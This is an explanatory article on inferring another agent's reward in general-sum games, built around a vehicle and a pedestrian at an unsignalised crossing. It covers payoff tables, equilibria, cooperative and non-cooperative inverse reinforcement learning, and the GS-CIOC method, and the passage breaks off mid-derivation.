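# Learning another agent's reward and acting toward it when interests partly conflict, as in traffic

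## How a crossing becomes a game with two rewards

Robotics, machine learning and game theory all study the formal problem of how one agent can observe another, infer from its behaviour what it is trying to achieve, and choose its own actions accordingly, while the second agent may be doing the same. The problem is simplest when both agents have the same aim, and an old and thorough theory covers the case where their aims are exactly opposite. Traffic mostly falls between these cases. When a driver and a pedestrian meet at an unsignalised crossing, one without traffic lights, both want to avoid a collision but each would like to go first, and this conflict remains if software replaces the driver.

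The *learner* is the agent that must act knowing its own reward but not the other agent's. At the crossing, this is the vehicle, or more exactly its driving software. The *other party* is the agent whose reward the learner infers, here the pedestrian. Technical papers often call the other party the "expert", even when it has no special skill.

### Rewards, policies and Markov games

A reward function scores each state and action for one agent. A cost is a negative reward. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. "Brake whenever someone is within a metre of the kerb" and "brake nine times out of ten" are both policies. With one agent, this setup is a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, where the agent uses trial and error to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible.

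That model has no room for a second agent that adapts. Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, objected that it reduces everyone else to a part of the environment with fixed behaviour. Pedestrians are nothing like that, since they slow down or hurry because of what the vehicle does. A Markov game repairs the omission. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a transition rule that gives the probability of the next state from the present state and everyone's simultaneous actions, and a separate reward function for each agent. Each agent tries to maximise its own expected total,

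E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9 per second, 100 points that arrive in three seconds count as about 73 now, so delay has a price.

*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the two-agent version with a fixed number of steps. At a crossing, the state would hold both parties' positions and speeds, and the actions would be to speed up, hold speed or brake. For an intersection without signals, *Inverse Learning in 2 × 2 Games* (Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko, 2026) reduces the state further, to each party's distance from the point of conflict divided by its speed. A vehicle 30 metres away at 10 metres per second is three seconds from that point, and a pedestrian 3 metres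 away at 1.5 metres per second is two seconds from it. With only one second between them, either could still pass first.

### One crossing in four numbers a side

Much of the problem can be studied in a single moment of that longer game, when each side commits to going or waiting. Two players with two options each give four outcomes, and the players' payoffs (the total reward each collects) in those outcomes define this smaller game. Each cell lists the vehicle's payoff first.

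| | Pedestrian goes | Pedestrian waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Vehicle goes** | −100, −150 | 100, 50 |
| **Vehicle waits** | 50, 100 | 40, 40 |

Three of these cells adapt the scoring rule of an experiment in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Each player starts with 50 points, and the first to cross gains 50 more. A collision wipes out both scores and takes 100 points from the vehicle and 150 from the pedestrian. The experiment also penalized changes in speed, which the table leaves out. The 40s in the last cell are an illustrative assumption, because a trial ended only when someone crossed or the two collided, so the experiment had no score for mutual waiting. They are slightly below the 50 that a player gets by yielding because a stand-off delays both players.

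Game theorists classify games by how the players' rewards relate. When rewards are identical, the two numbers in every cell match. If the pedestrian's payoffs were the same as the vehicle's, both would prefer the vehicle to go first, and they would only need to make sure that both knew it. In a zero-sum game, the rewards are opposite, so the two numbers in every cell add up to zero. Real pedestrians don't have rewards opposite to the vehicle's, because they would then gain 100 points from a collision.

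A general-sum game assumes no fixed relation between the players' rewards. Zero-sum games are a special case (Hu, 1998, *Learning in Markov Games with Incomplete Information*), but the hard cases are those where the rewards neither match nor sum to zero. The crossing is one of these, with the two rewards in its four cells summing to −250, 150, 150 and 80. Both parties rank a collision last, but they disagree about which of the two 150-point outcomes is better. According to Mao and colleagues, earlier work on learning a reward during interaction mostly assumed that the rewards either match or sum to zero, which leaves out cases such as a vehicle and a pedestrian at an intersection.

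The game in the table is a version of "chicken", named after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. It is a common model for this kind of encounter. The review *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II* (2020) describes a "sequential chicken" model by Fox and colleagues, in which an autonomous vehicle and a pedestrian each choose between continuing and slowing down. The survey *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that researchers often model unsignalised intersections as a conflict over priority.

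### Three equilibria, one of them dangerous

Unlike in a Markov decision process, the best policy in a game depends on what the other side does, a difficulty that Littman stresses. The usual substitute for a best policy is a Nash equilibrium (equilibrium for short), a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own.

The table has two pure equilibria, meaning equilibria in which neither party chooses at random. In one, the vehicle goes and the pedestrian waits. The vehicle would drop from 100 to 40 by waiting, and the pedestrian would drop from 50 to −150 by stepping out, so neither has a reason to change. In the other, the pedestrian goes and the vehicle waits. The vehicle would drop from 50 to −100 by going, and the pedestrian would drop from 100 to 40 by waiting. The other two cells are not equilibria, because either party would do better to wait if both would otherwise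 collide, and better to go if both would otherwise stand still.

So there are two stable arrangements, and the payoffs don't determine which one occurs. A traffic light solves this problem by choosing one each time. If it favours each side half the time and both obey, each averages 75 points and they never collide. Aguirre Salazar and colleagues discuss the general form of this scheme, a correlated equilibrium, in which a shared signal assigns each player an action and neither gains by disobeying. At a crossing without a light, the parties have to settle the order between themselves.

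In the third equilibrium both sides choose at random. A player has reason to randomise only if going and waiting are worth the same to it; otherwise it would simply take the better option every time. Let p be the probability that the vehicle goes and q the probability that the pedestrian goes. For the pedestrian,

- going is worth −150p + 100(1 − p) = 100 − 250p;
- waiting is worth 50p + 40(1 − p) = 40 + 10p.

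The two are equal when 260p = 60, which gives p = 60/260, or about 23%. For the vehicle,

- going is worth −100q + 100(1 − q) = 100 − 200q;
- waiting is worth 50q + 40(1 − q) = 40 + 10q.

These are equal when 210q = 60, so q is about 29%. Since the two choose independently, they collide in p × q of their meetings, or about 6.6%. In another 55%, both wait. The average payoff is about 43 for the vehicle and 42 for the pedestrian, so each does worse than it would if it always yielded and the other always went.

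Those averages also suggest a way to interpret the assumed 40s. If a stand-off leads to another round of the same game, it is worth the value of that next round, reduced by the delay. A value of 40 then means that the delay reduces the payoff by roughly 5 to 7%, which is at least not absurd.

Other payoffs give the same pattern. *Expectation vs. Reality* (2024) analyses a one-shot crossing game with an equilibrium in which the vehicle keeps its speed and the pedestrian waits. For some settings, the game also has an equilibrium in which both choose at random, with the vehicle keeping its speed with probability 1/4 and the pedestrian crossing with probability 1/2. The product of these probabilities is 1/8, so the pedestrian steps in front of a vehicle that has not slowed in one meeting out of eight.

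It is doubtful that people behave this way. In the random equilibrium, each side's probability of going depends on the *other* side's payoffs. Doubling the pedestrian's collision penalty to 300 would cut the vehicle's probability of going to about 15% and leave the pedestrian's at 29%, even though the pedestrian has more to lose. For the same reason, the pedestrian goes more often than the vehicle in this equilibrium. Yang and colleagues found instead that the vehicle was more likely to pass first when the two started on equal terms. The comparison is loose, because their game unfolded in continuous time and the game in the table does not. Still, the mismatch agrees with the conclusion in the title of Kalantari, Yang and colleagues (2023), *Driver-Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings Are Not in Line With the Nash Equilibrium*. An equilibrium is better used to check whether an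 arrangement is stable than to predict what a pedestrian will do.

### When the vehicle should wait

A vehicle at the crossing can decide using its belief about the pedestrian, without assuming any equilibrium. This belief is the probability q that its software assigns to the pedestrian going. By the two formulas above, going is worth 100 − 200q to the vehicle and waiting is worth 40 + 10q. Going is therefore better when q is below 60/210, or about 28.6%, and the vehicle should wait when q is higher. At q = 10%, going is worth 80 and waiting 41. At q = 50%, going is worth 0 and waiting 45.

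This threshold depends somewhat on the assumed 40s. It would rise to 40% if mutual waiting scored 0 and fall to 25% if it scored 50. The two pure equilibria would remain in both cases.

The collision penalty matters far more. A real vehicle should not accept a one-in-four chance of hitting someone. The vehicle in this game does so only because its penalty for a collision is no larger than its reward for passing first. With a penalty of 10,000 points instead of 100, the threshold drops to about 0.6%. The threshold also ignores the pedestrian's loss of 150 points. A vehicle that gave some weight to the pedestrian's reward (the altruism weight, λ) would wait at lower values of q.

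### Working back from behaviour to reward

The threshold depends only on the vehicle's own payoffs, but the belief q depends on what the pedestrian wants, which the vehicle must infer from the pedestrian's actions.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and searches for good behaviour. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a car that has to merge into a busy motorway lane and models the preferences of the driver already in that lane. The main obstacle, which the survey traces to Ng and Russell, is that many reward functions explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour, since it makes every action equally good. Doubling every reward, or adding ten points to each, leaves the best policy unchanged.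 At the crossing, a pedestrian who waits for an oncoming vehicle shows only that she prefers waiting to a collision, and she would wait whether the penalty for a collision was 150 or 15,000. The question of whether behaviour can single out one reward function is called identifiability.

A second obstacle is that people do not always take their best option, and a method that assumed they did would rule out the correct reward after a single mistake. Most methods therefore assume noisy rationality, meaning that people choose better actions more often but not always. In the logit formula that Aguirre Salazar and colleagues use, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × the value of that action), where β (λ in their notation) measures how consistently the person chooses well. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the probability of the best action approaches 1.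 Suppose a vehicle has clearly stopped for a pedestrian, so that going is worth 100 to her and waiting 40. She goes 65% of the time with β = 0.01 and 95% with β = 0.05. If the vehicle is clearly not stopping, she still steps out 12% of the time at β = 0.01, but only about once in 22,000 times at β = 0.05. In simulated traffic without any coordinating signal, Aguirre Salazar and colleagues found that estimators built on correlated equilibrium no longer fitted well, while a model of noisy responses predicted 72.6% of actions correctly. Those drivers were also simulated, so the result is limited evidence about people. Noise also helps identify the reward, because how often someone errs depends on how much is at stake. Some ambiguity remains, since doubling all the payoffs and halving β produces exactly the same behaviour.

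### Two problems for the learner

The vehicle at the crossing thus has to infer what the other party wants and choose its own action based on that belief. A method can do one of these well and the other badly.

An invented example shows how they connect. Suppose that hurried pedestrians go 60% of the time and cautious ones go 5% of the time. A vehicle that considers both kinds equally likely estimates q at 32.5%, which is above the threshold, so it waits. The pedestrian then slows near the kerb, which cautious pedestrians do 80% of the time and hurried ones 20%. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she is hurried falls from one half to one fifth. If each kind's chance of going stays the same, q falls to 16%, and the vehicle should go under the table's payoffs. The vehicle can make this decision without being certain which kind she is, because the evidence has brought q below the threshold.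 With the 10,000-point penalty, however, the threshold is 0.6%, so the vehicle should wait even for a pedestrian it knows is cautious, and telling the two kinds apart would not change its decision.

Hu builds the same division into a definition of equilibrium for games in which agents cannot see each other's payoffs. Each agent's belief must be consistent with what happens, and its strategy must be the best response to that belief. Mao and colleagues build the division into their learning problem, in which the learner knows its own reward and observes how encounters unfold. At one level, the learner finds the reward function that makes the other party's behaviour most likely. At the second, it uses that function to look for a policy that maximises its own reward.

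The two levels depend on each other because the learner takes part in the encounters it learns from. A vehicle that waits at every crossing will collect plenty of evidence about how pedestrians behave in front of a stationary vehicle, but none about how they respond to a moving one.

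## Shared and opposed rewards as the two limiting cases

A pedestrian who knows that a vehicle is learning from her behaviour may act differently to help or mislead it. Which she prefers depends on how her reward relates to the vehicle's. The theory is most complete for the two extreme cases, when both receive the same reward and when one gains exactly what the other loses.

### Why a shared reward makes teaching worthwhile

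*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a game (CIRL) between a human and a robot. The reward function depends on a quantity θ, which stands for what the human wants. The human sees θ at the start, but the robot has only a prior, which gives a probability for each possible value of θ. Both see the state and each other's actions, and after each step both receive the same reward, computed with the true θ.

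The robot's goal is to maximize the human's reward, and only its estimate of that reward changes. It does not copy the human's desires, so if it learns that someone wants coffee, it should bring the coffee rather than want to drink it.

Since the robot's later actions also earn reward for the human, she benefits if the robot knows θ and may accept a smaller reward now to teach it θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot considers all values of θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

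Suppose θ is 0.49. A human who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each item, worth 1. The robot would conclude that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, the robot infers that she values them about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50, so she loses 0.02 on her own items but gains 4.1 on the robot's. In general, the total is worth 92(1 − θ) if both make only staples and 51 if both split evenly. The even split is therefore better when θ is above 41/92 (about 0.45) and, by symmetry, below 51/92 (about 0.55).

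Standard IRL assumes that people act as if nobody were learning from them, so it would misinterpret this human's actions. An experiment in a simulated navigation task compared demonstrations that collected the most reward with demonstrations chosen to teach. The reward-collecting demonstrations went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while the teaching demonstrations also visited other good spots. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the robot did better on its own after the teaching demonstrations. A program generated both kinds, so the experiment supports the claim that people have an incentive to teach but does not show that they act on it.

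### Two agents treated as one

Games in which agents share a reward but see different things are usually very hard to solve, because each agent must reason about everything the other may have observed. In CIRL the only private information is θ, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues can replace the two agents with one imaginary coordinator, who sees what both can see but not θ. At each step the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a rule, such as "step forward if you are in a hurry, otherwise stay". The human applies the rule to her own θ, and her action gives the coordinator evidence about θ.

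The coordinator faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of a single agent that cannot see the whole state. The POMDP's hidden state is the pair of world state and θ, so 100 world states and 5 possible rewards give 500 combinations. The robot can act optimally using only the current state and its belief about θ, without remembering the whole history.

But nobody can program the human to follow the coordinator's rules, as the researchers acknowledge. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when the human and the assistant must each learn their part over many rounds. In the long run, its algorithms earn at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the reward that the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee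 a larger share unless a widely believed conjecture about computation is false. So two parties who want the same thing can still coordinate badly. Practical methods have also advanced, from earlier experiments with around ten possible rewards or fewer to *AssistanceZero* (2025), which works with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

### Learning by changing the other party's situation

*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2021) studies how a learner can choose its own behaviour to avoid gaps in its evidence, such as those that arise when a vehicle always waits. The learner commits to a policy, and the human sees it and responds, so each new policy is a new environment for the human.

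In one test, the two agents move a cart through a grid of locked rooms. The human steers and knows where three rewards are. The learner does not know, but it can unlock two doors at a time. Each choice of doors creates a different maze, and the human's route through it gives new evidence about the rewards. The learner improved over successive mazes and ended up performing much better than standard IRL applied to a single maze. When the simulated human made errors, repeated observations of the same maze still helped, but new mazes helped much more.

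Kleine Büning and colleagues also proved that if the learner can create any environment, one well-chosen environment identifies the reward up to its scale and an added constant. They call this condition very strong, and a vehicle at a crossing does not meet it, though the vehicle can use the same idea in a more limited way.

Seeing a pedestrian wait for an oncoming vehicle doesn't reveal whether her collision penalty is 150 or 15,000. Suppose instead that the vehicle goes with probability p and she knows p. With a collision penalty of C and the other payoffs unchanged, she does better to go whenever p is below 60/(C + 110), which is 23% for a penalty of 150 and 0.4% for 15,000. A vehicle that went 5% of the time could therefore tell the two penalties apart, because she would step out only if hers were 150. Unlike in the locked-door case, the most informative behaviour here is dangerous, because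 the vehicle would hit her one in every twenty times she stepped out.

### Why an opponent hides its aim

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept the one-sided knowledge of CIRL but replaced the shared reward with a zero-sum game. In this game, N-CIRL, an attacker knows θ and a defender does not. Neither sees rewards during play, so the defender can learn the attacker's aim only from the attacker's moves, which gives the attacker a reason to make them uninformative.

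Bayes' rule shows what hiding involves. After action a in state s, the belief in each possible aim θ becomes

b′(θ) = π(a | s, θ) b(θ) / Σ π(a | s, θ′) b(θ′),

where b is the old belief, π(a | s, θ) is the probability that an attacker with aim θ takes that action, and the sum runs over all possible aims θ′. If attackers with every aim would act alike, the probabilities cancel and the belief stays where it was. The cost is that at least some of them must pass up a better move.

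To weigh that cost, Zhang and colleagues break the long game into single-stage games. The value of a state and belief, v(s, b), is the result of one round in which the attacker maximises and the defender minimises

reward in this round + γ × expected v(s′, b′).

The second term covers the whole future, including later losses from having revealed something. If we start with a guess for v and repeat this calculation, the guess gets steadily closer to the true value.

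The attacker can compute b′ because it knows its own strategy π, but the defender does not know π and so cannot. The defender instead uses an auxiliary "dual" game in which the attacker picks its own aim and receives a bonus that depends on the choice. In place of a belief, the defender keeps a list of these bonuses, one for each possible aim. When it plans a move, it also works out which list it will use next for each action and new state it might see, so afterwards it only has to observe which action and state occurred. With the right starting list, a strategy that is optimal in the dual game is optimal in the original one. *Two-Player Zero-Sum Differential Games with One-Sided Information* (2025) uses the same method in continuous time and takes the starting list from how the value of the original game changes with the belief.

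Zhang and colleagues tested the method on simulated computer networks. The attacker could have any of ten aims and chose which weaknesses to exploit. Each attempt succeeded 80% of the time unless the defender had blocked it. On average, attackers earned less against a defender using the method than against one that had inferred an aim from past attacks and treated it as fixed. The fixed aim was usually wrong, however, so the comparison mainly shows the benefit of continuing to learn when aims change. The researchers explain the result by arguing that an attacker cannot pretend forever, because it must eventually go for its real target.

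### A thief who feints

Their smaller example involves a thief and a guard, who each choose between a museum and a gallery in two rounds. A theft is worth θ to the thief at the museum and 1 − θ at the gallery, and it succeeds half the time if the guard is there. The thief's θ is 2/3. A guard who relies on old records showing θ = 1/3 protects the gallery twice and loses 2/3 each time, or 4/3 in total. A guard who chooses the first site by coin toss, sees the thief go to the museum and then protects the museum loses 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6 on average.

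This second guard assumes the thief's first move isn't meant to mislead, and a thief who knew that could exploit it. By going to the gallery first, the thief earns 1/4 on average. The guard then protects the gallery, and the thief takes 2/3 from the unguarded museum. The total of 11/12 is more than the 5/6 the thief would earn by going to the museum both times.

The guard can limit the damage by trusting the first move less. Suppose θ is equally likely to be 1/3 or 2/3, and the guard follows the thief's first choice with probability x. For a thief who prefers the museum,

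- the honest plan earns 1/2 + 2/3 − x/3;
- the feint earns 1/4 + 1/3 + x/3.

These are equal at x = 7/8. In equilibrium the thief feints half the time, so the first move carries no information, and each plan earns 7/8. The guard still does far better than with the outdated records, but not as well as the original example suggests.

In other zero-sum models, a player also hides what it knows for a while and then reveals it. In an example in *State-Constrained Zero-Sum Differential Games with One-Sided Information* (2024), the informed player acts as if it had no preference until a certain time and then acts on its real one. Milzman and Maity (2026), in *On Type Deception in Linear-Quadratic Differential Games*, calculated when an evader should stop hiding which direction it moves better in. The best time was partway through the chase, and it was closer to when the pursuer lost its advantage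 if that loss was more abrupt. The evader is hiding an ability rather than a reward, but the trade-off is similar.

### The crossing under each assumption

The table shows what happens to the crossing if one replaces its payoffs with shared or opposed ones. The vehicle's payoff comes first.

| Outcome | Original | Shared | Opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both go | −100, −150 | −150, −150 | −100, 100 |
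| Only the vehicle goes | 100, 50 | 50, 50 | 100, −100 |
| Only the pedestrian goes | 50, 100 | 100, 100 | 50, −50 |
| Both wait | 40, 40 | 40, 40 | 40, −40 |

With the shared reward, the vehicle should go only if it thinks the pedestrian has less than a 10/260 chance of going, or about 4%, compared with 29% originally. Even then, it goes only because she prefers yielding to a stand-off. The vehicle has no destination of its own, so on an empty road it has no reason to move. Adding the passengers' wishes would bring back the conflict and go beyond CIRL, which has only one human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a robot that serves several people with competing aims, but only as a possible extension. The shared game also keeps both pure equilibria. If each expects the vehicle to go first, neither gains by acting differently alone, although both would prefer the pedestrian to go first.

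Under the opposed payoffs, the vehicle's best defence is to go with probability 1/21, or about 5%, which guarantees it an average of about 43 points whatever the pedestrian does. A real pedestrian would often let the vehicle pass, which would give her 50 points and the vehicle 100, but the vehicle cannot count on this if it assumes that she wants to lower its payoff. The vehicle therefore hardly ever goes first under either assumption, because with shared rewards it places no value on its own progress and with opposed rewards it expects the pedestrian to act against it.

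### Honest signals and bluffs in between

Neither mathematical shortcut works for the original crossing, because the coordinator requires both parties to want to increase the same total, and the dual game requires one party's gain to equal the other's loss. The incentives to teach and to mask both remain, and which one applies can depend on the signal.

Suppose the pedestrian waves the vehicle on. If the vehicle goes, she gets 50 by waiting and −150 by stepping out, so she has no reason to wave unless she intends to wait. With opposed payoffs, she could wave to lure the vehicle forward. Now suppose she walks briskly towards the kerb as if to cross. If the vehicle stops, she can get 100 instead of 50, even if she would not have stepped in front of it otherwise. The wave is therefore more reliable evidence of her intentions than the brisk walk.

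The invented hurried and cautious pedestrians show the same problem. The vehicle went when a pedestrian slowed near the kerb because those who slowed were mostly cautious. But a cautious pedestrian loses 50 points by slowing, since the vehicle would otherwise have waited for her. If cautious pedestrians learn this and slow less than about 27% of the time instead of 80%, slowing no longer brings the vehicle's estimate below its threshold, and the vehicle waits for everyone.

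A collision is bad for both the pedestrian and the vehicle, which limits how much she can gain by bluffing. If the vehicle would otherwise pass first, actually stepping out is better for her than yielding only when the chance that it stops is above 80%. At exactly 80%, her expected reward from stepping out is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × (−150) = 50 points, the same as from yielding.

Li, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2024) studied these mixed incentives directly in *Intent Demonstration in General-Sum Dynamic Games via Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations*. When planning, their informed agent considers how its actions will change both the physical situation and the other agent's estimate of its aim. In one simulation, a human and a robot carry a table that starts at an angle of about 35°. When the human wanted about 63°, correcting the robot's belief was worth the effort. When the human wanted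 about 17°, the human mostly left the belief alone, and the robot learned more slowly than it would have from a human who ignored its learning. In both cases, the human's costs were lower than those of a human who ignored the robot's learning.

They also proved that, under certain conditions, the informed agent does strictly better than if the other agent had known its aim from the start. This depends on the other agent treating each action as a sincere pursuit of some aim, and on the informed agent knowing the other agent's initial estimate and how it will update. Pedestrians could similarly manipulate a vehicle that interprets their behavior in a fixed and predictable way.

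## Learning both parties' rewards at a zebra crossing from observed behaviour

A vehicle needs some model of a pedestrian's reward before it meets her, and recordings of earlier encounters are an obvious source. In such recordings both parties' rewards are unknown, and each party's actions depended on what they expected the other to do. In *Diversity in Action*, Muench, Oliehoek and Gavrila (2020) proposed general-sum multi-agent continuous inverse optimal control (GS-CIOC) for this problem. Inverse optimal control is another name for inverse reinforcement learning, common where actions are continuous quantities such as acceleration. The same three researchers, with Muench now publishing as Neumeyer, extended the method from two agents to any number in the journal version, *General-Sum Multi-Agent Continuous Inverse Optimal Control* (2021).

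Most earlier methods make one of two simplifying assumptions. Some treat the other party as a moving obstacle whose path is fixed in advance, which reduces the problem to ordinary single-agent IRL. Others assume that both parties coordinate perfectly to maximise one shared reward. Neither assumption fits the crossing, where each party reacts to the other and both want to go first.

### The other party's policy inside the calculation

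In GS-CIOC each agent is noisily rational: the probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q), where Q is the action's value. For agent i in state x, the value of action uᵢ is

Qᵢ(x, uᵢ) = average over uⱼ of [ rᵢ(x′, uᵢ, uⱼ) + Vᵢ(x′) ].

Here x′ is the next state, rᵢ is agent i's own reward and Vᵢ is the value of everything that follows. The average is over the other agent's possible actions uⱼ, weighted by that agent's policy πⱼ. This reflects the assumption that neither party sees the other's move before making its own.

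The value of a state is a "soft" maximum over the agent's own actions,

Vᵢ(x) = log ∫ exp(Qᵢ(x, u)) du,

and the two formulas together form the soft Bellman equation. The running table shows what they do. A pedestrian who expects the vehicle to go 20% of the time values going at 0.2 × (−150) + 0.8 × 100 = 50 and waiting at 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 40 = 42. With β = 0.05 she goes about 60% of the time. An ordinary Bellman equation would value her situation at 50, the better of the two options. The soft version gives about 60, which consists of the 47 points she collects on average and a bonus of 13 for the randomness (entropy) of her choice. Without that bonus she would have no reason ever to take the worse option.

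GS-CIOC has no separate β because its reward weights already include β as a factor. A weight of 3 could stand for 60 points at β = 0.05 or 150 points at β = 0.02.

### From a recorded encounter to two bell curves

For continuous actions these integrals usually have no exact formula. Muench and colleagues therefore take the recorded movements as a reference trajectory and approximate everything close to it. They replace each agent's reward with a quadratic function,

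reward ≈ constant + slope × deviation + ½ × curvature × deviation²,

and treat the motion as linear. Q is then quadratic too, and the exponential of a quadratic with a peak is a Gaussian, or bell curve. The mean of each policy is the action with the highest value. Its precision, the inverse of its variance, depends on how sharply the value falls on either side, so someone who would lose a lot from a small change of pace varies her pace little.

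The calculation starts at the last time step, where V is zero because nothing follows. Each agent's mean depends on the other's, so the means have to come from a set of simultaneous linear equations. One of the 2020 experiments makes a convenient example. Two pedestrians walk towards the same goal, and both receive

r = −α₁(x₁² + x₂²) − α₂(u₁² + u₂²) − α₃(u₁ + u₂)²,

where x is a pedestrian's position relative to the goal and u the step she takes. The α₁ term draws them to the goal, the α₂ term penalises long steps, and the α₃ term favours steps that cancel out, which pulls two people on opposite sides together. If one step remains, the first pedestrian's mean step is

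μ₁ = −(α₁x₁ + α₃μ₂) / (α₁ + α₂ + α₃),

with x₁ now her position before the step, and the second pedestrian's formula is the mirror image. Take α₁ = 0.2, α₂ = 1 and α₃ = 3, and place them 20 units from the goal on opposite sides. Solving both equations together gives each a step of 3.3 units towards the goal. If the first pedestrian assumed that the other would stand still, she would move less than one unit.

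Once both policies for the last step are known, the value of reaching that step is known too. This value is again quadratic, so the same equations apply one step earlier, and so on back to the start.

### Adjusting the reward weights

The algorithm starts with a guess at the weights, computes both policies around the recording, and calculates how probable those policies make the recorded actions. It then adjusts the weights to raise this probability and repeats. Every stage is an explicit formula, so a computer can calculate how each weight affects the probability. Unlike many rival methods, the algorithm does not have to retrain simulated agents after every change to the weights. Neumeyer and colleagues report that one pass over 500 data points takes about 160 milliseconds on a single processor core.

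With one-dimensional actions, each recorded action contributes

½ log M − ½ M d²

to the log-likelihood, apart from a constant, where M is the policy's precision and d the distance between the recorded action and the policy's mean. Doubling every weight doubles M but leaves d where it was. The best overall scale is the one at which M equals 1 divided by the average of d². In other words, the size of the inferred rewards comes entirely from how erratic the behaviour is.

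At a crossing, the approximation compares what a pedestrian did only with slight variations on it, such as waiting a little further back, and never with the very different alternative of crossing first. Muench and colleagues accept that their solutions therefore need not be Nash equilibria, since an agent may have a better response far from the reference trajectory. GS-CIOC thus learns mainly from how people adjust their speed and makes little use of the evidence in their choice of who goes first.

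### A selfish and a partly cooperative pedestrian

The 2020 paper includes a simulation of a car yielding to a pedestrian at a zebra crossing. The car and the pedestrian start at rest, each six units from the point where their paths meet, and move for 12 time steps. Both have quadratic rewards for keeping to their lane, for their speed and for approaching their goal. The car's reward has an additional term that discourages it from nearing the crossing point until the pedestrian has passed.

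In one version, the pedestrian receives only her own reward. In the other, she also receives the car's reward for approaching its goal, so she speeds up at the beginning and clears the crossing sooner, which lets the car move off earlier. She does not receive the car's other rewards, such as those for speed and lane-keeping. Muench and colleagues count this selective sharing as an advantage over methods with one shared reward, where each party would have to adopt all of the other's rewards.

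A slower method that solves the soft Bellman equation on a grid produced average paths similar to those from GS-CIOC, though the GS-CIOC paths were sometimes slightly to one side. GS-CIOC also underestimated the variation in the car's movements, because the car's extra term is not quadratic. GS-CIOC took about half a second on a graphics processor.

The simulation shows that concern for the other party changes how people cross, but Muench and colleagues set all of its rewards by hand. They did not test whether an observer could infer the pedestrian's concern from how she walked. Their pedestrian also has no penalty for a collision and can ignore the danger because the car is sure to yield, which removes most of the conflict in the running example.

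### How well the method recovers known rewards

The evidence on inference comes from simpler tests with known weights. Muench and colleagues generated 2,000 encounters between the two walkers with weights of 0.2, 1.0 and 3.0, started the algorithm with all three weights at 1, and recovered the true values to one decimal place. They also recovered the weights when one walker had 0.4, 1.5 and 2.5 and the other kept the original values. GS-CIOC also generated the data, so these tests mainly confirm that the inference works when its assumptions hold exactly.

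The researchers then broke an assumption by generating encounters with the single-brain model. GS-CIOC now inferred weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.6, about half the true values. The walkers' average paths had hardly changed, but coordination allowed each walker to offset the other's deviations, so both could vary more. The correlation between their deviations was −0.7, against −0.1 without coordination, and the variance was 1.9 times as large. The formula for the last step predicts nearly the same figures, with a single-brain correlation of −α₃/(α₁ + α₂ + α₃), or −0.71, which roughly doubles each walker's variance. Because the inferred scale of the rewards depends on how erratic people are, the extra variance from coordination makes the rewards appear about half as large.

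Treating the other walker as a moving obstacle caused a different error. For the walker with weights of 0.4, 1.5 and 2.5, the single-agent version of the method (CIOC) inferred about 0.25, 1.0 and 1.95. These estimates are all too low, but by different factors, so the balance between her aims is also wrong. The interaction appears about a quarter more important relative to the goal than it was. This may be because CIOC takes the other walker's actual step as known in advance, and so attributes her failure to compensate for that step to carelessness.

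The test in the journal version was harder because a separate program generated the behaviour. In one scenario, two agents approach an intersection at right angles, and the algorithms have to infer only how strongly each wants to avoid a collision. In another, one agent wants to be near a second agent, while the second wants the first to be at a particular place, so the second walks there and the first follows. The attraction between them was quadratic in one set of runs and bell-shaped in the other.

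| Inferred weight | True value | GS-CIOC | CIOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a collision, agent 1 | −8 | −7.1 | −6.1 |
| Avoiding a collision, agent 2 | −8 | −7.3 | −6.3 |
| Where the follower should be, quadratic attraction | 25 | 23.9 | 0 |
| Where the follower should be, bell-shaped attraction | 25 | 34.3 | 0 |

CIOC did almost as well as GS-CIOC at the intersection. It achieved about 90% of the possible improvement over ignoring the interaction when predicting agent 1's actions. Neumeyer and colleagues conclude that single-agent methods are worth trying where the interaction is limited. In the leading scenario, however, CIOC could not learn the leader's aim. It treats the follower's path as fixed, so it cannot explain the leader's behaviour as an attempt to influence that path. A driver who creeps forward to make a pedestrian wait is leading in this sense.

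GS-CIOC's estimate in the last row of the table was 37% too high, yet the rewards it inferred predicted new behaviour almost as well as the true ones, with a combined log-likelihood of −3.37 against −3.36. Good predictions are therefore weak evidence that the inferred rewards are right.

### One crossing rate and three collision losses

The running table shows how far such an ambiguity can go. Suppose an observer sees a pedestrian go in 60% of her meetings with vehicles and knows all her payoffs except her loss in a collision, C. If she expects the vehicle to go with probability p, going is worth −Cp + 100(1 − p) to her and waiting 50p + 40(1 − p). Going therefore has an advantage of

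60 − p(C + 110).

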